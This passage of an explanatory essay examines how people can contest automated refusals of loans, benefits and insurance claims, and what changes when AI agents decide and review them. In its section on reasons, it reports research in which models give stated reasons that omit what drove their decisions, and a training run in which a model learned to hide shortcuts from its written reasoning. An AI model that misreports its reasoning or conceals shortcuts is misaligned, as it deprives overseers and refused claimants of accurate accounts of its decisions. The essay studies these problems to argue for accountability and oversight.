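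The simplest ground for contesting a refusal is a mistake in the data. If the bank trusts its model, and the model would have approved Katrin without the other woman's phone bill, the bank has no good reason to uphold the refusal. Huang and Grote (2026) discuss a similar case in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. An explanation would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio. The bank could more easily show her its record and ask whether it was correct.

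A person might also have relevant evidence that the model didn't use. A student flagged by cheating-detection software could produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Katrin could produce a letter confirming when she will return to full pay. Decisions that use more of the relevant evidence should be more accurate on average, but the model can't calculate how much Katrin's letter matters, so she has to persuade a person.

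The third kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 such models, of which 60 would refuse Katrin and 40 would approve her. Whether or not her data justify a loan, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her, so a bank that picked one at random had at least a 40% chance of misjudging her. This doesn't prove that the bank misjudged her, since the 60 that would refuse her may be right, but it is a good reason for a person to look at her file.

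Huang and Grote set a lower bar, defining contestability as giving a person information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. To trigger a review, the information only has to show a serious possibility of error. By that standard, the applicant who should have asked for 38 more might have a case. Huang and Grote think such information could be especially powerful if it shows a rejected job applicant that the model would have selected her had she been white.

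It can be difficult to get an explanation that helps a person contest a refusal, because many counterfactual explanations can be true at once and the institution can choose the one that suits it. An employer might tell an applicant that she would have got the job if she had a PhD, which may be true but gives her nothing to dispute. She can't rule out discrimination by checking one characteristic at a time, because a model might favour white men without favouring white applicants or male applicants overall. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations of one or more to check.

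People may also fail to recognise useful evidence when they get it. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whose hospital uses a model that predicts he will develop chronic fatigue. The explanation he gets is that his risk would have been low if he ate meat. The model has learned that vegan diets are often low in iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. To use the explanation, he has to know how these facts are connected.

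The two papers therefore agree that a single explanation is usually not enough. They disagree mainly about the institution's motives. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that it wants to make correct decisions, and they leave conflicts of interest for future work. Huang and Grote assume that its interests may conflict with those of the person it refused, which is more realistic for an insurer that keeps the money when it refuses a claim. Evidence that would persuade an honest bank may not persuade such an insurer to change its decision, so someone else may need the power to overrule it.

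### A right to test the decision

Both papers propose letting people query the model themselves. Stewart's version, counterfactual interrogation, is the most detailed. A person would have 30 days after a refusal to request access to a test version of the software. She could then resubmit her case up to 50 times with different facts and see how her score changed, without seeing the model itself. The institution would have to test her case on the version used to refuse her.

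Suppose Katrin does this with the credit agency's model. She needs a score of 65:

| What she changes | Score | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | The starting point |
| Removes the phone bill | 71 | The mistaken record caused the refusal |
| Enters her full pay | 63 | Her leave lowered the score, but restoring her pay isn't enough |
| Enters a different postcode | 66 | Her address can decide the result |

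Katrin has a strong case based on the phone bill. The postcode also gives her reason to demand an explanation, though the bank may have a legitimate one. Under Stewart's proposal, an institution has to justify the difference if a change that seems irrelevant reverses its decision. If the institution has deleted the old model, whoever hears the appeal should presume in Katrin's favour.

Such a right might have exposed Robodebt quickly. A woman who had worked only from July to December could have entered those dates and seen her A$2,275 debt fall to zero, even without the payslips to prove them. It would have helped Louis less, because SafeRent's model had no input for her 16 years of paying rent on time.

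One objection is that people would learn to manipulate the software. Stewart replies that 50 attempts can explore less than 1% of a typical model's possible inputs, and that civil rights groups have long sent test applicants to landlords without causing widespread cheating. But an applicant doesn't need to explore the whole model. She could find the lowest acceptable income among 1,000 possibilities in ten attempts by repeatedly halving the range. This matters little if the bank checks her payslips, but more if it relies on facts it can't verify. Huang and Grote add that privileged people may be better placed to exploit what they learn. Stewart would let only licensed representatives test fraud-detection software.

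Institutions could also cheat by programming their software to detect a test and behave better during it, as some carmakers did in emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests of their own to catch this.

Showing only the scores protects most of a company's secrets. However, Huang and Grote warn that someone with enough queries might reconstruct a model or infer private information about other people. Limiting the number of queries reduces this risk, but also makes an honest applicant more likely to run out before she finds the problem.

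The cost of testing is harder to judge because no trial has measured it. Stewart compares the proposal with disputes over American credit reports. People file about 8 million of these a year, and each costs $5 to $10 to handle, or $40 million to $80 million a year, but that is a different process. Huang and Grote also want case workers to help people choose their questions, which would add to the cost. An institution that automated to save on staff would probably resist paying for these workers.

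### Remedies that change the incentive

Better evidence helps only people who challenge a refusal. If 5% of those refused do so, an institution can lose most of its appeals and still profit from its mistakes. Several other remedies are meant to change this.

**Putting the burden of proof on the institution** stops it from treating silence or lost paperwork as proof, as Human Services did in Robodebt. It can also improve access to evidence, because the institution can lose if it doesn't produce any. Uber lost its case in Amsterdam because it could not show what its reviewers had done. Shifting the burden works better for debts, accusations of fraud and cuts to existing benefits than for new applications, since a bank can't know Katrin's income unless she documents it.

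Continuing payments during an appeal protects people who can't go without them, and it means the institution saves no money by delaying. American Medicaid rules generally let people keep their existing services if they appeal in time, and a court order restored the Idaho plaintiffs' budgets while their case went on. But a state may try to recover the cost from people who lose, which could discourage those who are unsure of their case. Continuing payments also doesn't help new applicants, who aren't receiving any yet.

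**Reviewing every refusal without waiting for an appeal** helps people who don't know they can appeal or are too ill to do it. In the earlier example, an institution gained an average of $283 by wrongly refusing a $300 claim. If it had to review every refusal at $100 each, and reviewers caught 80% of the wrong ones, it would lose an average of $40 on each wrong refusal. If software caught the same share for $1 each, the institution would still gain $59. A cheap review could correct many more mistakes than appeals do, but it would leave some incentive to make them.

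In Medicare Advantage, when an insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. This may partly explain why insurers reverse more appealed refusals there than in Marketplace plans, though the plans also cover different patients and kinds of care. The review happens only after someone appeals, so it doesn't cover most refusals.

Publishing overturn rates lets regulators and journalists compare insurers, and a high rate might persuade patients to appeal. American insurers began publishing these rates in 2026 under the new federal rule, so it is too early to tell whether publication changes their behaviour. An insurer can also lower its overturn rate by rejecting good appeals. If 100 people appeal against wrong refusals, an insurer that reverses only 20 of them looks more accurate than one that reverses 80. Regulators would need to publish appeal rates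 as well, and check a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

**Penalising repeated reversals** has the same weakness if the insurer decides the appeals itself, so the penalty should depend on reversals by an outside body. The penalty also has to be large when few people appeal. WISeR's contractors lose a payment when a patient wins, but the loss is too small to remove their incentive to refuse.

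**Reopening similar cases when an institution loses an appeal** could have the greatest effect on a faulty rule. Suppose a rule wrongly denies 1,000 people $300 each. If 50 appeal and 40 win, the institution keeps $288,000. If a single win obliged it to reopen every case the rule decided, it would have to repay everyone, including the 950 who never appealed. In Robodebt, the tribunal rejected averaged debts in 431 cases, but the department kept averaging. Michigan's review of 62,784 fraud findings shows that an agency can reopen old decisions on a large scale.

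An institution with this duty would have a strong reason to avoid losing a first case. It might quietly concede to anyone likely to win, as Human Services tried to do when it reduced Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero, so the duty should also cover cases that the institution concedes. The duty would not help much with a refusal that was wrong because of one person's unusual circumstances.

### Appeals written by AI

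Patients can now use AI to write an appeal in minutes. Fight Health Insurance, a free tool that the software engineer Holden Karau launched in 2024, drafts letters for people whose insurers refused to cover their care, and ordinary chatbots can do the same. This makes it easier to appeal over a small sum. But AI can't supply a medical record that the patient doesn't have, and a letter that cites a made-up study could damage a good case.

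We know little about how much these letters help. Even if 80% of a company's customers won their appeals, its letters might have made no difference, since 81% of appeals in Medicare Advantage succeeded in 2024. People who look for such a tool may also have stronger cases than people who don't. A better test would offer the tool to a random half of refused patients and compare how many in each group eventually got their care.

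Insurers can use software to answer the letters, which could cancel some of the benefit. The $300 example shows how. Suppose AI raises the appeal rate from 5% to 20%:

| Situation | Wrongly refused people who win | Insurer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Few people appeal, and each appeal costs $100 to handle | 4% | $283 |
| AI letters raise the appeal rate to 20% | 16% | $232 |
| The insurer also cuts its handling cost to $5 | 16% | $251 |
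| Its software also rejects more good appeals, so only 40% succeed | 8% | $275 |

In the last situation, twice as many people win as before AI, but the insurer gains almost as much from its wrong refusals as it did at the start. The figures that insurers must publish don't separate AI-written appeals from other appeals, or automated replies from replies by doctors, so they can't show whether this is happening.

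Appeals could also become less informative if AI makes the letters easy to write. When a letter takes an afternoon, the effort is some evidence that the patient or her doctor thinks the case is strong. If everyone can send a polished letter, reviewers have to find the strong cases in other ways. An insurer might respond by demanding more documents, which would restore some of the burden that AI had removed.

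If the insurer rejects her appeal, a patient in a Marketplace plan has to request an outside review herself, and she may not know that she can. An AI tool could tell her about the review and write the request too.

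## What changes when the decision is made by a more capable AI agent?

Robodebt's software averaged people's incomes, and SafeRent's produced a score. An AI agent can do much more of the job. It works through a task in many steps, using tools and making choices with little human direction. An insurer's agent could read a claim, ask the hospital for missing records, decide whether to pay, write to the patient and answer her appeal.

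Institutions are moving toward letting more capable AI agents make decisions, though there is little public evidence of agents refusing people on their own. Health insurers used to apply AI mainly to claims for care already received, but they now also use it to help decide which treatments to approve beforehand, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026). Customers have agents too, as Insurance Business reports in *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief* (2026). Semuels's *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (2026) encourages patients to use AI to contest denials. Most evidence about how agents might affect accountability comes from laboratory tests of language models and from the simpler systems that institutions already use.

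### An obedient agent in an unaccountable office

Suppose a city housing office has an agent handle rent subsidies. It tells the agent to refuse any claim still incomplete after 14 days, and to decide appeals by the same rules. Rosa's landlord won't sign one of the forms because he is trying to evict her, so the agent refuses her claim. She appeals and explains about the landlord, but the rules make no exception for this, so the agent upholds the refusal. In its monthly report, the agent correctly tells the managers that every refusal followed the policy.

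The office has full control of this agent. It wrote the instructions, can inspect every step, and has managers who can tell the agent to stop at once and be obeyed. But the office is not accountable to Rosa, because nobody who could change the 14-day rule will ever hear about her landlord. A more obedient agent would not help her, because this one already obeys the office, just as Robodebt's software did what officials had designed it to do.

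An office can also lose control of an agent for a while and still remain accountable to claimants. The agent might ignore its instructions and refuse 500 valid claims, and the office might discover this through appeals, pay the claimants and explain publicly what went wrong.

Much AI safety research aims to make agents do what their operators intend. Accountability depends on that work, since an office can hardly answer for an agent it can't direct or inspect. But the research doesn't protect Rosa if the operator's instructions are the problem.

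### Reasons that don't match the decision

The fluent reasons a language model gives for a decision may not reflect what produced it. A clerk's confused letter could at least alert someone that the decision behind it was confused.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They changed one detail in a file and checked whether the decision changed and whether the model gave that detail as a reason. When they added a sentence about the applicant's religion to 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it refused one, saying the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem, and approved the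 other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The effect was small and the model is now old, but the stated reason would have led the refused applicant to dispute his debts rather than the role of religion in the decision.

Training can make a model's stated reasons less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's safety work on a recent model. That model's safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), discusses a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. During the run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in its answers also rose by 26%, so by the end it was taking roughly four times as many unmentioned shortcuts. In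 a comparable run without this pressure, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often, which suggests that the penalty made it mention them less.

An insurer could have the same effect on its agent without intending to deceive anyone. If it trained the agent to write letters that survive appeals, and penalised any letter that mentioned cost, the agent might learn to leave cost out of its letters while still letting it affect decisions. Managers would then read the same misleading reasons as patients, so the insurer would lose some control over the agent. No experiment has tested this with real refusals, and Google's result came from a single run.

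An agent's explanation is still evidence about how it decides, but a reviewer shouldn't treat it as a record of what happened. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that the explanations of every model tested helped other models predict that model's behaviour. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

A reason can also be accurate but incomplete. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) describes a family who apply for public housing. They have too much in savings and also own a suitable home, and either fact rules them out. A small model, Gemma-4-12B, told them only about the savings. If they reduced their savings and reapplied, they would be refused again because of the home.

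The best models mostly avoided this mistake. In 92% to 99% of cases where a refusal had several causes, they named facts that could reverse it if changed. Their average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent causes. Telling weaker models to list every rule behind the refusal helped them considerably, and an institution could do that at almost no cost.

Incomplete reasons are hard to detect automatically. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models apply written rules to cases, and on average 40.2% of the correct decisions came with incomplete justifications. One response rejected a claim because of a missed deadline, although the claimant had a valid waiver. The rejection was still correct because the policy did not cover the claim, but the claimant could successfully contest the deadline before finding that out. The best of 17 automatic evaluators ranked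 a complete justification above an incomplete one only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### When an agent also decides the appeal

An institution can have the same agent decide both claims and appeals. An appeal may then correct a random error, but if the agent consistently misreads a certain kind of document, it will probably do so again.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in software code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model together found 56.7%. But this combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than just a different one.

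Models from different companies also share mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Song notes that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave language models the items that one automated grader had most confidently got wrong. The models repeated the grader's mistake in 242 of 252 verdicts, about twice as often as expected if the errors had been unrelated. The grader's most confident mistakes are an extreme sample, and grading answers is different from deciding claims.

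Appeals correct fewer mistakes when the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots. If an agent wrongly refuses 1,000 people and they all appeal, a reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes leaves 200 people wrongly refused. A reviewer that misses 600 of the mistakes because it shares the agent's blind spot, and catches 80% of the other 400, leaves 680. Both reviewers might score the same on a general accuracy test.

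A mistaken decision can also influence later ones through an institution's records. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models decide borderline requests under public policies, such as a game store's refund rules, when shown three similar past cases. Changing only the recorded outcomes of those cases from refusal to approval raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by about 42 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by about 33. DeepSeek approved one refund request in none of six tries when the past cases were refusals and in all six when they were approvals.

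If an agent looks up past decisions, one wrong refusal can lead to others, and an agent deciding the appeal may consult the same records. The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases and nearly identical past cases. With less similar cases, the effect for DeepSeek fell to 9 points. The same tendency could also help claimants. If an institution recorded each successful appeal as the correct outcome, its agent would be more likely to approve the next similar borderline claim. In Robodebt, by contrast, hundreds of successful appeals had no effect on anyone else's debt.

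Researchers disagree about whether models also favour their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier work that found such a preference and studies it in hiring. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable advantage for a model's own text over text by other models. If models favour model-written text in general, claimants who write their own letters would be at a disadvantage.

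### Fewer staff and more vendors

When an office replaces its caseworkers with AI agents, it loses the record of any objections the caseworkers would have made. Robodebt's managers ignored a compliance officer's warnings, but her email to the head of the department later helped the royal commission establish what the department's leaders had been told. An institution could instruct an agent to report suspected illegality, but it could also remove that instruction.

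Agents can also make it harder to work out who decided. Suppose an insurer's agent asks a vendor's agent to summarise 300 pages of a patient's records. The vendor's agent uses another company's model, which leaves out a line about her two recent falls. The insurer's agent then refuses her a place in a rehabilitation hospital. The insurer can say it relied on the summary, the vendor can say the insurer made the decision, and the model's developer can say it never promised perfect summaries.

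California doesn't let any of these companies argue that the AI acted on its own, and the *Mobley* ruling allows a vendor to be liable without releasing the institution that hired it. Neither settles how to divide the fault between vendor and institution. The patient shouldn't have to resolve that before she can get a decision corrected. A simple rule would make the insurer answer to her for every company's part in the decision and leave it to recover its losses from the vendor.

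To reconstruct the refusal, an investigator would need the agent's instructions, the version of each model, the documents and past cases it consulted, and the messages it exchanged with other agents. Each agent would also need an identifier showing which company ran it. The investigator must also be able to run the case again with one fact changed to see whether the decision changes, because the agent's logged reasoning may omit factors that influenced it.

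The records also have to last. The EU's AI Act will require institutions that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Someone who first hears about a debt from a collector two years later could find that the logs are gone.

Another approach is to give the language model a smaller role. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) proposes that in benefit cases the model should only extract facts from documents. A separate system containing the legal conditions would then calculate whether the person qualifies and record how each condition affected the result. If the documents suggest both that an applicant is unemployed and that she has a regular income, the system would have the model recheck the income evidence. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a model translates the eligibility rules into formal logic, and conventional software applies them. If the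 rules accept a medical exemption in place of passing a test, the software can't refuse an exempt person for failing the test. The paper found this kind of mistake in leading language models.

These designs make a decision much easier to inspect and repeat. *Confidently Wrong* acknowledges that they don't ensure that the rules match the law. Robodebt's software consistently applied an unlawful formula.

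### What 97% accuracy means for a million claims

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four similar ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when models had to answer correctly across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

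Suppose a claims agent with the same 97% accuracy handled a million claims. It would get 30,000 wrong, but the error rate among its refusals could be much higher than 3%. If 900,000 of the claims were valid and the agent made mistakes equally often on valid and invalid ones, it would refuse 27,000 valid claims and 97,000 invalid ones. About 22% of its refusals would be wrong, so citing the system's 97% accuracy would be a poor answer to someone who appealed a refusal.

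The 86% figure also means that in about one group in seven, the model failed at least once on a task it could usually do. Two neighbours with nearly identical claims might therefore get different answers, or one of them might get a different answer by applying again. The inconsistency would help a claimant who found out about her neighbour's result, but most people would have no way to find out.

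The benchmark's rates can't predict how an agent would perform on real claims. The researchers picked starting questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so an agent reading typed forms might do better. Claims also take more steps than these questions, so an agent has more chances to make mistakes and to correct them. Because human caseworkers are inconsistent too, an institution would have to test its agent and its staff on the same files, including repeated and slightly altered ones.

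### What agents could do for the people refused

Agents could also find wrong refusals that nobody appeals. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a study of US disability benefits by the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's mistakes. He wanted agencies to treat accuracy as a management problem instead of waiting for people to complain. Checking more decisions used to mean paying staff to read more files. If an agent could review a refusal for $2, checking all 4.1 million of Medicare Advantage's refusals in 2024 would have cost $8.2 million. If it had found half of the roughly 530,000 that may have been wrong, that would have been about $31 for each one found, plus the cost of having a person confirm it.

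Investigators can rerun an agent's decisions with one fact changed, as they can with simpler software. Arcuschin and colleagues' method also generates its own list of details to test, so a regulator doesn't have to guess in advance what might affect decisions. They found, for example, that one model favoured job applicants who spoke better Spanish without giving this as a reason.

Claimants' own agents could gather and submit evidence as well as draft appeals. Rosa's agent could find the eviction notice in her email, ask the court for a copy of the landlord's filing, and send both to the ombudsman along with the rule that had excluded her. But the housing office could refuse to deal with her agent, or have it deal with another agent that had no power to change anything.

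### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that there is a much larger danger that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many small steps, without a sudden leap in AI or any hostile system. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. A government that depends on civil servants, taxpayers and soldiers has to keep enough of them willing to take part. As AI takes over the work, that reason to serve people weakens, yet each institution may have good reasons of its own to keep replacing people with AI.

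The housing office is a small example. It saves money by replacing its caseworkers, and Rosa loses the only people inside it who might have taken her side, even though nobody there plans to take power away from tenants.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. The history of refusals suggests another objection, that institutions' need for human workers never gave claimants much protection. Los Angeles County turned away homeless people when its welfare offices were full of human staff. Outside pressure, mainly from courts, eventually helped people there and in Robodebt, and courts can overrule a fully automated office as easily as one run by clerks.

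That objection holds only while the outside bodies remain independent. If tribunals and regulators come to rely on the same models as the offices they supervise, they may make the same mistakes, and the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* would apply to them too. Automated refusals illustrate how the process might begin, but they are very weak evidence that it would end in the existential catastrophe Kulveit and colleagues fear.

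### What oversight would require

The older programmes and the tests of language models suggest four requirements for agents that can refuse people. For each requirement, the evidence of the problem is stronger than the evidence for the proposed solution.

| Requirement | What the evidence supports | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A named office that answers for each refusal and can change the agent's rules | In Idaho, hearing officers couldn't raise a budget. In Robodebt, rulings reached officials who changed nothing. | That naming the office would make it act |
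| Preserved records that let an investigator repeat the decision | Idaho's formula had errors that lawyers found only after the state disclosed it. Models' stated reasons can omit what affected a decision. | Which of an agent's records matter most, and how long to keep them |
| An appeal to someone independent of the institution and the model | Language models share many errors, and two reviews by one model miss errors that a mixed pair finds. | That the results carry over to benefits and insurance, and that people would catch what models miss |
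| An outside body with power to suspend the agent | Robodebt continued for more than two years after the first ruling against averaging. Court orders protected plaintiffs in Idaho and Arkansas while their cases went on. | What error rate should trigger a suspension |

The housing office could meet the first requirement by naming a department on Rosa's letter, but this would help her only if the department could make an exception or rewrite the 14-day rule. The department should also have to report what it changed after appeals. Otherwise, it could become another office that receives complaints and does nothing about them.

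An appeal can be independent even if a person doesn't read every file. Agents could approve the clear cases and pass the rest to a human reviewer with enough time and authority to disagree. The reviewer should see Rosa's explanation before the agent's recommendation, because people often defer to software once they have seen its answer.

The power to suspend an agent is useful only if the office can work without the agent. If the office has dismissed its caseworkers, suspending the agent could also stop everyone's rent subsidy, and a judge might hesitate to do that. The office would need enough trained staff to handle urgent cases, and a rule that existing payments continue during a suspension. Keeping those staff would use up some of the savings that made the agent attractive.
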